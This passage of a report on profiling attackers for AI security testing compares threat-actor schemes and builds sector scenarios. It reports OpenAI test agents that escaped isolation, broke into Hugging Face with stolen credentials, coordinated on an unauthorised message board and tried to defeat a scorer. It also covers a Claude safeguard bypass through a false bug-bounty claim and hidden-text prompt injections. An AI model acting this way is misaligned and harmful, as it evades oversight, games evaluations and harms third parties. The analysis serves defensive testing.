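Intel began its catalogue of attackers in 2005 because its risk managers kept arguing about what words like "spy" and "hacker" meant. *Threat Agent Library Helps Identify Information Security Risks* (Casey, 2007) describes 22 types of attacker, from government spies to untrained employees, although its tables list only 21. Each type has a value for each of eight attributes: intent, access, outcome, limits (how far the attacker will break the law), resources, skill, objective and visibility. Motive became the ninth attribute in 2015.

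Casey estimates that the library cut the time for one risk assessment by 30 per cent, mainly because the participants no longer had to agree on definitions first. This is Intel's own estimate for a single project, so it's weak evidence of how much time another company would save. The skill scale is also of limited use, since 12 of the 21 types have the highest skill level.

STIX is a standard data format for exchanging information about threats, maintained by the standards body OASIS. OASIS's *STIX v2.1* (2025) includes a "threat actor" object that resembles Intel's library, probably because Casey offered the library to the committee on an OASIS mailing list in July 2016. Unlike Intel's library, which describes types of people, a STIX threat actor object describes an actual person or group. It therefore has fields for aliases and for the dates when the actor was first and last seen, and an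 analyst can link it to victims and malware.

The table gives the freight company's attacker, who wants to sell customer data, in both schemes.

| Attribute | Intel's library | STIX |
|---|---|---|
| Type | No exact match | Criminal |
| Motive | Personal financial gain | Personal gain |
| Aim | Theft, by copying the data | "Steal customer data for sale" (free text) |
| Skill | Minimal | Minimal |
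| Resources | Individual | Individual |
| Access | External | No field |
| Knowledge of the model | No field | No field |
| Tolerance of being caught | Wants to hide both the attack and his identity, but will commit a serious crime | No field |

Intel's library has no exact match because its Thief is an insider and its Data Miner is a professional. Casey expected such mismatches and advises risk managers to choose profiles by their attributes instead of their names.

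"Minimal" skill is a poor description of the freight company's attacker in both schemes. In STIX, it describes people who run programs written by others and can't research their own targets. This attacker chose a company with an email agent and wrote the hidden paragraph himself, but he may not know how to program. STIX's seven skill levels measure competence with computers and malware, whereas a prompt injection may need only a persuasive sentence. Testers would do better to write down what the attacker can do, such as "can write hidden text in an email, cannot write software".

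A STIX user can add the missing fields as an extension. But software that doesn't recognise the extension may ignore it, so the organisations exchanging profiles have to agree on the fields beforehand.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, examines how to protect a model's weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to copy it exactly. It uses a single scale with five levels of "operational capacity". The attackers range from opportunistic criminals to well-funded state operations, and the fifth level covers the top-priority operations of the world's most capable cyber institutions. A level describes an operation, so the same intelligence service could be at the fifth level when it attacks a leading AI laboratory and at a lower one when it attacks a freight company.

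RAND's scale is useful for deciding how much security to buy. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, which concerns the theft of research know-how, matches each of the five attacker levels with a level of security. But the scale ranks attackers by capacity and leaves out motive, so a hospital can't use it to tell whether criminals would prefer its patient records or its appointment assistant. The freight company's attacker would rank near the bottom, along with many others that call for quite different tests.

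Machine-learning researchers have their own convention, which describes only what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's design and weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only inputs and outputs. A grey-box attack is anything in between, such as when the attacker knows the design but not the weights. An attacker can move from one category to another. For example, researchers who started with an ordinary phone were able to copy image-editing models out of Google Photos.

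These labels suit a malware detector better than an agent. In Zenity's attack on its replica of a customer-service agent, the first prompts made the agent disclose its sources and tools. Zenity's researchers never needed the model's weights, so the attack would be labelled black-box throughout, even though these disclosures made the theft possible. A profile for an agent should therefore list separately what the attacker knows about the agent's model, instructions and tools. With that addition, Intel's attributes are the best of the four starting points for an attack scenario, because they describe types of attacker and include access.

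### What Anthropic's banned accounts reveal

All of these schemes except the machine-learning labels treat skill or resources as a sign of danger. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) tested part of this assumption on 832 of the accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, chosen because there was enough detail to analyse them. Anthropic summarised each account's activity, identified the techniques and matched them to version 18 of ATT&CK, which produced 13,873 observations, or about 17 per account.

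Most of the 832 account holders used Claude to prepare attacks, with 574 (69 per cent) using it to develop tools, mainly malware. Only 54 (6.5 per cent) used it for lateral movement, which means getting from one computer to others inside a victim's network.

Anthropic gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score has three parts: the threat the person poses, how much the model contributed to the requested harm, and the actual or possible impact. Anthropic added the parts, whereas traditional risk formulas multiply such factors, so a zero in one makes the whole score zero. An account with 25 points for threat, 30 for the model's contribution and none for impact would score 55. Guru and colleagues chose addition because they wanted to notice people who had built working malware but had not yet used it. They acknowledge that the score therefore measures how worrying a case is and doesn't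 predict whether an attack will succeed.

The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33.5 per cent in the first six months to 56.1 per cent in the second. Chance is unlikely to explain this rise of 22.6 percentage points. If each half contained 416 accounts, random variation would rarely produce a gap of more than about 7 points.

A change in which accounts Anthropic caught and documented is a more plausible alternative. Suppose the attackers stayed the same, with 335 of every 1,000 at medium risk or above. If those 335 became 2.5 times as likely as the others to end up in the sample, their share of it would be:

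335 × 2.5 / (335 × 2.5 + 665) ≈ 56 per cent

That would produce the whole increase even if the attackers had not changed. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may have contributed, but they also point to a change in behaviour. Searching for accounts on a victim's system became 8.9 per cent more common and automated data theft 6.2 per cent, while developing tools fell by 12 per cent. These shifts are in the direction they describe but are small compared with the two-thirds rise in the share of riskier accounts. The median number of techniques was 16 in both halves. Many accounts just below the threshold could also have moved into the higher category after a slight increase in their scores, so the average scores for each half would be better evidence than the categories.

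Technical skill correlated with the rest of the score at r = 0.28, and the number of techniques correlated with the score at r = 0.27. These linear relationships account for about 8 and 7 per cent of the variation (r²), respectively. Guru and colleagues conclude that both are weak predictors of how much AI helps an attacker.

There are two reasons to be careful with the figure for skill. The best attackers are presumably also the best at avoiding a ban, and a sample without them has a narrower range of skill, which usually lowers a correlation. Anthropic also judged people by what they did on its own products, where Claude may have supplied some of the apparent skill. Errors in grading lower a correlation too, and statisticians correct for them like this:

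corrected r = observed r / √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

If both measures had a reliability of 0.7 (an invented figure), the corrected correlation would be 0.28/0.7, or 0.40. That would still leave most of the variation unexplained, so the finding that skill alone is a poor guide probably still holds. The study doesn't support the stronger claim that skill no longer matters.

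The 54 accounts that used Claude for lateral movement (moving between systems inside a network) had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Guru and colleagues call this the strongest marker of a high-risk actor. But their scoring gives such activities the highest risk weight, which may explain part of the difference.

The best argument given for a new attribute is a single case. The group behind an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025 had the maximum risk score of 100, yet it used only 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts. It had set up Claude Code to carry out many stages of the attack with little human involvement. Counting techniques would not have revealed this, so it makes sense to record how much of an attack the attacker can delegate to an AI.

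The study contains almost nothing about attackers of AI systems, because all 832 accounts used AI as a tool. It also covers only Anthropic's AI, so attackers who prefer other models are missing. Version 18 of ATT&CK predates the AI techniques that MITRE added in October 2026, so if somebody had used Claude to write hidden instructions for another company's chatbot, Anthropic would probably have recorded it under a more general heading. Testers can still cautiously conclude that an attacker with little skill may have a capable model to help, so "minimal skill" is no longer a good reason to leave complicated attacks out of a test.

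### Researchers, users, insiders and applicants

Many organisations use much shorter lists than Intel's. According to *Attacker Lists*, the telecoms company Verizon names organised crime, state-affiliated groups and activists as the three regular kinds of attacker. The security firm Securosis adds competitors and replaces activists with "unsophisticated" attackers. Most of the people in ATLAS fit none of these categories.

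Researchers are the largest group, because 50 of the 68 case studies are demonstrations. Jamieson O'Reilly, who published the poisoned OpenClaw add-on, deliberately ran code on strangers' computers, but only to display a warning. He fits neither category in Intel's library, where hostile attackers intend harm or misuse and non-hostile ones cause harm by mistake. STIX also excludes him, since it defines a threat actor as someone believed to have malicious intent.

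Case studies can mislead people who write criminal profiles from them when the attacker was a security researcher. A researcher may have weeks to spend on one product and stops before doing damage. A criminal's profile that copies the researcher's skill and patience would lead to tests of attacks that criminals may never bother with, and copying the restraint would understate the damage.

Other attackers are ordinary users. The people who taught Tay to produce abuse had no special access and needed no skill beyond typing. They resemble Intel's vandal and the STIX "hacker", who breaks into systems for the thrill. Some users don't mean to attack anything. Guru and colleagues imagine an inexperienced person who experiments with a coding agent and accidentally produces an attack program that spreads by itself. A testing team that starts by asking who would want to do harm will miss this person.

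Insiders are better covered. Intel marks 8 of the 21 attacker types in its library as insiders, and *A Field Guide to Insider Threat* (Casey, 2015) uses the library to identify the 60 most likely ways insiders cause harm. The best documented example involving AI is still the sabotage by data labellers in the survey by Grosse and colleagues. The labellers worked for a partner company, so a profile that defined insiders as an organisation's own staff would have excluded them. STIX's definition includes contractors and others the organisation trusts with internal access.

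That case also supports Casey's argument for recording motives. He suggests that a company can sometimes stop a disgruntled employee by offering counselling before they do harm. The labellers felt threatened by automation, so a frank conversation about their jobs might have protected the data better than another filter.

Companies can also be attackers. Intel and OASIS both list competitors as a type of attacker, and the three laboratories that Anthropic accuses of copying Claude would fit that type if the accusation is true. A company or person might also attack somebody else's AI to get a favourable decision from it. For example, a job applicant might use a line of white text on a CV to instruct the employer's screening assistant to rank it first, or a hotel might hide an instruction on its website for travel assistants to recommend it over its rivals. None of the 18 incidents in ATLAS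 is of this kind, but this is weak evidence that such attacks don't happen, because an employer who sees only a high ranking has no reason to report anything.

Most of the applicant's profile is easy to write: external access, little skill, no money and a strong wish to go unnoticed. The objective is harder to record because Intel's choices are to copy, destroy, injure or take something, or not to care which. None of these fits an applicant who wants to change a decision and leaves the employer's files and software intact. STIX can record this aim because its field for goals is free text. The applicant may also see the hidden line as a harmless trick rather than a crime, so a threat of prosecution may deter fewer applicants than thieves.

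### AI agents that attack without orders

The July 2026 attack on the model hub Hugging Face is harder to profile because no person intended it. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, with some safeguards off to measure their full abilities, and had tried to isolate the agents from the internet. According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, agents got around those controls from 8 July, found other people's login credentials exposed online, and broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems between 11 and 13 July. Most of the activity came from a research model OpenAI never meant to release, and some came from its GPT-5.6 Sol model.

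Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, informed Hugging Face the same day and made the connection public on 21 July.

OpenAI also invited outside investigators. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them went on to join the attack.

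Many of the agents had impossible tasks. According to OpenAI, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test (22 per cent), but these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up, and over time they turned to methods outside the rules. OpenAI found that it had unintentionally rewarded similar behaviour in training. In one case, an agent that had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original found a way to reach it, copied it and was rewarded for the correct answer.

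**Intent and motive.** OpenAI writes that the agents wanted to cheat by finding solutions online. METR concludes that they mainly wanted to understand how the automated scorer worked and were less interested in stealing answers. A Hugging Face employee who helped investigate told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved fairly cautiously. By all these accounts, the agents were trying to pass a test, but even investigators who could read their reasoning disagreed about their immediate purpose.

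METR's evidence also has limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, examined about 1,300 transcripts and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents. SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* quotes their admission that these agents had "significantly worse judgement and reliability than human researchers". OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, although METR states that nothing else important to the conclusions was removed without disclosure. A reader discussing *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* on the website LessWrong objected that the investigators had no access to the model behind most of the activity and had used one of the misbehaving models for the analysis.

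According to METR, the agents knew that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. They resemble Intel's "reckless employee", who knowingly bypasses safeguards to get a job done but intends no serious harm. That description fits from OpenAI's side, because the agents were working for it, but to Hugging Face they were outsiders with stolen credentials. STIX's definition would exclude them because they lacked malicious intent, but its list of attacker types contradicts that definition by including insiders who cause harm accidentally.

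**Skill.** The agents discovered and exploited previously unknown software flaws, which corresponds to "expert" in STIX. Their judgement was weaker. They worked out how to produce correct answers early on, but believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them, and spent much of their later effort trying to defeat that check. As far as METR could establish, the check didn't exist. A profile of such an attacker needs separate entries for technical ability and judgement.

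**Resources.** The resources were computing power and the number of agents, and OpenAI controlled both. It found that agents allowed more reasoning were more likely to join the message board. The closest of Intel's resource levels is "contest", a short-lived and perhaps anonymous collaboration that ends when the participants achieve a single goal. Intel had in mind people who compete to break into a system for fun.

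**Access and knowledge.** During the attack, the agents went from a restricted test environment to administrator-level control of some of Hugging Face's systems, so a profile should record both what an agent could reach and what its operator meant to give it. White-box and black-box labels don't apply to the break-in because the agents exploited ordinary software and exposed credentials instead of deceiving a model.

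**Limits.** Legal penalties don't deter an AI agent, so only its training, instructions and surrounding controls limit what it does. OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and software from its commercial products, and the tendency to break into systems outside the task fell by more than a factor of 100 in some comparisons. The experiments are preliminary, and OpenAI has an interest in showing that its products are safe. If the result holds, a profile has to describe a model in a particular configuration, because the same model can be far more dangerous in another.

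**Tolerance of being caught.** The agents hid their actions from the scorer but mostly not from people. METR found that they successfully disguised some of their actions in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI saw little evidence that they were trying to deceive human reviewers. Intel's visibility field allows only one answer, so it can't record that an attacker hides from one observer but not another.

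Profiles of agents also need new fields. RSAC, which organises security conferences, suggests asking which identity carried out an action, whether it was human, what task it was supposed to perform, whether the action stayed within the original purpose, and whether delegation gave the identity more access than it started with. These questions would also help with an agent taken over by a criminal, because an action can be permitted but unrelated to the task. However, the victim often can't answer them. For example, Hugging Face could see which systems the intruder had entered, but its assigned task was in OpenAI's records.

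## How do attackers, targets and scenarios differ between sectors?

A bank and a hospital can use the same attack scenario library, but they run different AI systems, attract partly different attackers and face different losses. ATLAS doesn't sort its cases by industry, so each organisation has to choose the cases relevant to it.

### Sixty combinations for one bank

To make a library specific to a sector, a team lists the AI applications used there, the actors with a motive to attack them, and the harms that could result. The team then combines the three lists, removes every combination with no plausible path from actor to harm, and ranks the rest by how much evidence supports them.

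Suppose a bank has five AI applications: a public chatbot, a face check for new customers, a fraud detector, an assistant that reads staff's mail and documents, and a coding agent. The four possible kinds of attacker are organised criminals, foreign spies, insiders and dishonest customers. The three harms the bank worries about are stolen customer data, wrong payments and service outages. That makes 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 combinations. Adding one entry to each list would double the number to 120 (6 × 5 × 4). Distinguishing five ways of getting in would turn the original 60 into 300.

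The team first removes harms that an application can't cause. This chatbot answers from public documents, so it has no customer data to leak and can't make payments. The fraud detector sends nothing outside the bank. If the face check or the document assistant fails, staff can do the work by hand, so the service continues. This removes five pairs of application and harm, or 20 combinations, because each pair is matched with four actors.

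Next come missing motives. The spies in this example don't want money, and the dishonest customers want nothing else, which removes another 10. Finally, three combinations have no route. Customers can't reach the coding agent, and neither criminals nor spies can retrain the fraud detector to block genuine payments. This leaves 27:

| Application | Customer data stolen | Money paid wrongly | Service stopped |
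|---|---|---|---|
| Public chatbot | None | None | Criminals, spies, insiders |
| Face check | Criminals, spies, insiders | Criminals, insiders, customers | None |
| Fraud detector | None | Criminals, insiders, customers | Insiders |
| Document assistant | Criminals, spies, insiders | Criminals, insiders, customers | None |
| Coding agent | Criminals, spies, insiders | Criminals, insiders | Criminals, spies, insiders |

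Criminals and spies who want the same data could send the document assistant the same email. If the team combines outside attackers wherever one test would cover them all, 19 scenarios remain.

It then ranks these by evidence. Criminals fooling the face check for money rank near the top, because the Shanghai tax fraud worked that way. A false payment through the document assistant ranks lower, since only researchers have demonstrated it. An insider corrupting the fraud detector ranks lower still, because no ATLAS incident closely matches it.

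This ranking is based on reports, so attacks that victims rarely notice rank too low. A team should therefore reserve one or two places for severe harms, even if there is little evidence of them. It should also record why it excluded each combination, so that it knows which ones to reconsider when the system changes. For example, if the bank later connects its chatbot to customer accounts, the team will need to reconsider eight of the excluded combinations.

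### How one research team chose nine scenarios

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) used a similar method in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* to estimate how much AI helps people attack ordinary computer systems. AI is therefore the tool in all their scenarios and never the target.

They considered five dimensions and kept three: actor, target and vector, which is the sequence of events that leads to the harm. They dropped the attacker's intent because it can usually be inferred from the actor and the vector, and the level of defence because it depends on the target. For actors, they used RAND's five levels of operational capacity. For targets, they sorted the sectors in official American and British lists of critical infrastructure into four groups, based on how attackers reach them, what attackers want and the effects of disruption. With the seven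 attack types in the classification they started from, even this coarse grid would have 5 × 4 × 7 = 140 cells.

Murray and colleagues used four rules to narrow the possibilities to nine scenarios. They favoured attacks that had been common in the past, removed unrealistic ones, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure, removed near-duplicates, and required that AI make a noticeable difference to the attacker. Someone writing scenarios about attacks on AI would have to replace the last rule, for example by requiring that the attacker manipulate, corrupt or copy an AI system, so that the scenarios cover more than an ordinary security test would.

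| Target group | Sectors include | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Financially attractive and data-rich | Finance, health, commerce, information technology | 6 |
| Critical infrastructure and control systems | Energy, water, chemicals, manufacturing | 2 |
| Espionage and state interest | Defence, government, communications | 1 |
| Logistics and national mobility | Transport, emergency services | 0 |

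The list groups finance with health, so it gives a bank and a hospital the same six scenarios, from phishing to ransomware. The transport row is empty, although the freight company with the email agent would belong there. It is empty because the list was cut to a manageable length, which doesn't mean that transport is safe.

### The threat reports behind tests of banks

Large European banks already have to choose scenarios in this way. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial institutions selected by the authorities to undergo a threat-led penetration test, a simulated attack based on intelligence about real attackers, at least once every three years (Regulation Tomorrow, *ECB issues TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide*). TIBER-EU is the European framework for running these tests. The ECB (2025), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, treats it as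 guidance because only DORA and its technical standards are binding. Those standards (European Union, 2025) require the company that supplies the intelligence to analyse both general and sector-specific threats.

The sector-specific part may come from a Generic Threat Landscape, a national report on the criminals and states that threaten the country's financial sector. Publishing one is optional, and where none exists, the intelligence provider has to describe the general threats itself before turning to the individual bank.

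The ECB's *TIBER-EU Targeted Threat Intelligence Report Guidance* (2025) describes the second step. The provider draws a table of the bank's critical functions against named attackers and writes each attacker's motive for targeting each function. Cells can be left empty. In the ECB's example, which has three functions and three attackers, the cell for the state-backed group and payments is blank. The provider must also explain why it left other attackers out.

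The provider uses this table to write a longlist, normally of at least six scenarios, that covers every critical function in the test. The bank then picks at least three, which must include one that threatens the availability of a service, one the integrity of data and one the confidentiality of information. One of the three or more may be a "scenario X", which anticipates a future development instead of copying a known attacker.

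The ECB's guidance doesn't mention AI, but it doesn't exclude AI systems either. A face check that lets people open current accounts supports a critical function, and providers must consider technological trends. They must also use the latest version of ATT&CK, which gained AI techniques in October 2026, so they can include prompt injection in a test without any change to the guidance. On present evidence, a fake selfie video could qualify as the method of a known type of criminal, but an instruction hidden in an email would probably have to be scenario X, the test's one speculative scenario. A bank could therefore include only one such speculative attack on its AI in each test.

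Britain has an equivalent scheme called CBEST. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) summarises 13 tests, in which simulated attackers used 469 successful tactics, about 36 per test. The testers most often imitated state-backed groups, organised criminals and malicious insiders, and the most frequent scenarios involved a compromised supplier, social engineering or an insider. The report describes AI as a technology that firms increasingly rely on and that helps attackers, for example in writing phishing messages. It reports no findings about an attack on a bank's own AI.

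The CBEST list also can't be used to estimate how often these attackers strike, because intelligence providers chose the scenarios for being plausible and severe. If next year's providers treat the list as evidence of frequency, they will choose the same scenarios again, and the repetition will be mistaken for further evidence.

European supervisors paid much more attention to AI in 2026, but mainly as a tool for attackers. On 7 July the ECB wrote to the banks it supervises about models that find software flaws and write code to exploit them. According to *ECB Requires Significant Institutions to Address AI-Enabled Cybersecurity Threats* (2026), the letter describes a lasting change in the speed and scale of attacks but no entirely new category of risk. Also in July, the ESRB (2026), which monitors risks to the EU's whole financial system, said the abilities of the most advanced models bring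 a structural increase in cyber risk.

The Bank of England has also begun its own scenario tests. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that they concern herding, in which AI agents that trade in financial markets all move in the same direction. Herding can happen without an attacker. Someone might try to start it by planting false news where the agents will read it, but that would be a separate scenario with its own actor and evidence.

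### Finance

Banks use AI to check identities, detect fraud, answer customers and help staff with documents and code. The evidence about who attacks banks is better than in most sectors. The first analysis of threats to European finance by ENISA (2025), the EU's cybersecurity agency, covers January 2023 to June 2024. According to BDO Malta's *Cyber Threat Landscape in the European Finance Sector*, it is based on 488 publicly reported incidents. Banks were the victims in 46 per cent of them. ABBL's *Cyber threats to European banks* (2025) adds that politically motivated hackers often overloaded banks' websites to make them unavailable.

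Customers notice immediately when their bank's website is down, but a quiet theft through a document assistant could be missing from a count of incidents. Vendor research covered by TechCentral.ie found that 46 per cent of companies believed attackers wanted their investment strategies or market data. Attackers with that aim would have good reason to avoid attention.

Few attacks on AI in finance are publicly documented. Among the ATLAS incidents, only the ProKYC kit for faking selfie videos clearly belongs to this sector. The research in TechCentral.ie also mentions attackers who hide prompt injections in web content. That is a reason to look for such attacks, but a general description is much weaker evidence than a case with a victim, a date and a sequence of steps.

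The only evidence that attackers can divert payments through a workplace assistant comes from demonstrations. Zenity made Microsoft 365 Copilot present the attacker's bank details to a user, but whether an accounts department would have sent the money depends on whether anyone calls the supplier before changing an account number.

The scenario most worth testing is therefore one in which a criminal buys a stranger's identity details and photograph, feeds a prepared video to the face check and opens an account for receiving stolen money. The attack should count as successful only if the account can receive and send payments, because a later check might stop someone who has passed the face check. MITRE's Fight Fraud Framework, which Cunningham and Dotter's page describes as a model of fraudsters' tactics and techniques, could help the team describe what happens before and after the video.

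### Health

A hospital can use AI to flag findings on scans, write up consultations, summarise referral letters and book appointments. In Murray and colleagues' grouping, a hospital has the same likely attackers as a bank, mostly criminals who want money or records they can sell. Their scenarios for this group include theft with purchased passwords and ransomware attacks in which the criminals also threaten to publish stolen files.

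The 18 ATLAS incidents list no hospital, clinic or medical device as a target. A hospital looking for evidence in the library therefore has to rely on incidents involving products it shares with other organisations. EchoLeak, for example, worked against Microsoft 365 Copilot, so hospitals and banks that used Copilot had the same flaw until Microsoft fixed it.

The demonstrations against Cylance's malware detector show that small changes to a file can mislead a classifier, but they are weak evidence that anyone could mislead a model that reads medical scans. An attacker would need to know how that model reacts and get the altered image into the hospital's systems. Someone with that access could perhaps change the written diagnosis instead, with much less effort. A team should look for a demonstration on a comparable medical product before ranking such an attack highly.

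Health differs from other sectors in the harm an attack can cause. A bank customer may recover money lost because an assistant left a line out of a summary, but nobody can undo the injury if a hospital's assistant leaves out an allergy. An attacker can cause this harm without stealing anything, and the omission can look exactly like an ordinary mistake.

A scenario worth testing combines a demonstrated method with an invented but believable motive. For example, a patient who has waited months for an appointment uploads a referral letter with a line of white text that instructs the assistant to rate the case as urgent. The attacker needs no technical skill and means no harm, but other patients move down the queue. The hospital can check whether the assistant assigns the same urgency to the letter with and without the line, and whether the line also makes it omit facts such as allergies. No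 such attack is on record in ATLAS, so the scenario should be graded "inferred", even though the injection method has been demonstrated.

### Energy and industry

Energy companies can use AI to forecast demand, predict when equipment will fail and detect intruders. The research on their attackers is unusually systematic. *A Global Analysis of Cyber Threats to the Energy Sector* (Sánchez, Elbez and Hagenmeyer, 2025) uses several databases to compare attacks on energy with attacks in general. It keeps the databases separate, so an incident that appears in two of them counts once in each.

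Their sources included 163 hacking groups in ATT&CK, 763 in the German database Malpedia, 3,329 incidents in the European research project EuRepoC, and 580 in a list from the American think tank CSIS. They also searched the AI Incident Database, which then had about 800 entries. Many descriptions were plain text, so they used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash to extract the country of origin, the country of the target and whether the case concerned energy.

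To check the model, the researchers took 100 energy incidents and 100 others from EuRepoC, where people had already recorded the victim's sector. The model sorted 84 per cent of the 200 correctly. It found 77 of the 100 energy incidents and wrongly labelled 9 of the others as energy. A simple search for 16 words and phrases such as "power grid" sorted 81 per cent correctly but found only 66 of the energy incidents. Some of the model's errors were disagreements about sectors, such as attacks on the American Department of Energy that EuRepoC lists under government, although energy is just as defensible.

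The same few countries dominated the records of attacks on the energy sector and of attacks in general. Russia and China led as origins and the United States as a target, although in Malpedia the Middle East narrowly led among energy targets. Attacks on energy were more concentrated, as one or two countries often accounted for most of them, and they clustered around armed conflicts. Recorded attacks between Russia and Ukraine rose around 2014 and much more steeply from 2022. An energy company can therefore reasonably change its list of likely attackers when a war breaks out nearby.

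Energy doesn't necessarily suffer more attacks than other sectors. Sánchez and colleagues cite a ranking of ransomware victims in 2023 that put energy 19th of 25 sectors.

A search of the AI Incident Database found very few energy cases, and the six listed are only loosely connected with energy. None is an attack on an AI system that an energy company was using. One involves robots that assembled batteries badly at a Tesla factory, another a smoke alarm that people could silence by accident, and a third a water utility whose algorithm gave bill discounts to wealthy customers. Fraudsters also used AI to imitate a voice and deceive the head of a British energy company, but AI was the tool rather than the target.

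The scarcity of real cases also makes the model's labels less reliable. The precision of 89.5 per cent that Sánchez and colleagues report applies to a test set in which half of the incidents concerned energy. Suppose that only 1 per cent of a database did. With the same error rates, the share of "energy" labels that were correct would be:

0.77 × 0.01 / (0.77 × 0.01 + 0.09 × 0.99) ≈ 8 per cent

Anyone who uses a language model to pick out a sector's entries from a large library will probably get many false matches and will need to read each entry the model selects, though the error rates may differ in the AI Incident Database.

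Energy companies may also rely on AI for defence. Sánchez and colleagues looked up which antivirus products recognised malware used by groups active against the energy sector. Two products that rely on machine learning, from Acronis and SentinelOne, detected about 47 per cent of the files, compared with about 88 per cent for the others. This is a reason not to rely on such a detector alone, but the files they missed may not have been designed to deceive the detectors, and only about 13 per cent of all the files were explicitly linked to attacks on energy.

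Attackers have also begun to use AI against industrial targets. OpenAI reported in 2024 that CyberAv3ngers, a group with suspected links to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, had used its models to research the controllers that run industrial machinery. In a more serious case in January 2026, an intruder broke into the water utility of Monterrey in Mexico. Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* reports that the intruder's AI identified a neighbouring industrial control network without being told to look for one. WaterISAC, the water sector's information-sharing body, stresses in *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* that the intruder had shown no expertise in such networks and still found a path towards one within hours. The attempt to log in to the control system's management page failed, according to CraftedSignal's *Threat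 Actors Use Claude AI to Target Water Utility OT Assets* (2026).

The case casts doubt on Murray and colleagues' rule that amateurs can't realistically attack critical infrastructure, but doesn't refute it, because the intruder never got into the control system. Still, a utility that ruled out every unskilled attacker for that reason should reconsider.

The only evidence of attacks on the sector's own AI comes from demonstrations. Sánchez and colleagues cite their earlier research on evading intrusion detectors that use machine learning in electricity grids. In the scenario to test, an intruder has already reached a utility's office network and wants to enter the control network. The intruder spaces out and disguises the traffic so that the AI detector classifies it as normal. The test should run on a copy of the network, because even harmless traffic can disturb old industrial equipment.

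### Government

Public authorities use AI to check identities, search for faces and deal with letters and applications. In some recorded attacks, criminals obtained public money by deceiving an AI system. The two clearest examples in ATLAS are the frauds against Shanghai's tax office and California's unemployment scheme.

In by far the best-known recent case involving AI and government, AI was the attacker's tool. Between December 2025 and February 2026, someone used Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to help break into a series of Mexican government bodies. MITRE added the campaign to ATT&CK in October 2026, along with attacks on American water utilities. ATT&CK is the right library for the campaign because the targets were ordinary government systems.

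The campaign began with the federal tax authority. Security Affairs' *Claude code abused to steal 150GB in cyberattack on Mexican agencies* also names the electoral institute, Mexico City's civil registry and several state governments among the victims. The attacker sent Claude more than 1,000 prompts and used GPT-4.1 to analyse the stolen data. To get past Claude's safeguards, the attacker claimed to be taking part in a bug bounty programme, in which companies pay outsiders to find flaws. SC Media's *Hacker exploits AI tools to breach 9 Mexican government agencies* reports that Claude Code executed about 75 per cent of the remote commands. This figure does not show what share of the decisions Claude made, since a single command to attack a new ministry may lead to hundreds of routine ones. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic investigated and banned the accounts.

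Even the basic facts vary between accounts. SC Media describes a single hacker and nine agencies. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government and private citizen records* also reports nine agencies but describes a small group of attackers. Security Affairs counts ten agencies and a financial institution, and Dragos counts 11 government organisations and the water utility. VentureBeat writes of 195 million taxpayers, but Mexico has only about 130 million people, so the figure presumably counts records, with some people counted more than once. Copying any of these numbers into a library without its source would make it look more certain than it is.

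The deception of Claude was itself an attack on a model's safeguards, and Anthropic can learn from it. The case is of almost no use to a Mexican ministry that wants to test its own chatbot, because no agency's AI was involved.

For ministries' chatbots and document assistants, the evidence again comes only from demonstrations on commercial products, but an attacker could hide instructions in a citizen's letter just as easily as in an email.

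A benefits agency would do better to begin with the Californian fraud. In the scenario, one person applies several times under different names, with forged documents and a genuine selfie each time. The face check should match every selfie to its document, so testing applications one at a time would miss the fraud. The agency has to test whether any part of the system detects the same face under two names. If privacy law prevents it from comparing applicants' faces, it can test the document checks instead.

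### Software development

Software companies use coding agents, models from public hubs, and add-ons that connect agents to other programs. ATLAS has more incidents from this sector than from the other four combined: the attack on Amazon Q, the hijacked Ray servers, and the malicious PyTorch package, Hugging Face models, and Postmark add-on. The attackers mostly used methods familiar from attacks on ordinary software.

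By contrast, the evidence for attacks that steer coding agents with hidden text comes from researchers' demonstrations. A development team that concentrated on these attacks would neglect the ones that criminals have already carried out.

The test scenario should follow the Postmark case. Months after the company approves an email add-on, an update starts sending a blind copy of every message to an outside address. The attacker needs patience and some programming skill but no access to the company. A test at the time of approval would pass the add-on because that version is harmless. The test should therefore check whether a control, such as a review of updates or a list of permitted recipients, detects the later change.

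Such an attack can also reach organisations in the other four sectors, because banks, hospitals and ministries all write or commission software, and many use the same coding agents and packages. Compromised suppliers were also among the most frequent scenarios in the Bank of England's tests.

### Which differences are real?

The five profiles look quite different side by side. The incident column covers only attacks on AI, so it omits the two ATLAS incidents in which AI was merely a tool.

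| Sector | AI in use | Actors with evidence | ATLAS incidents | Shown only in demonstrations | Scenario to test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | Face checks, fraud detectors, chatbots | Criminals, political hackers, states, insiders | 1 | False bank details from an assistant | Account opened with a fake selfie video |
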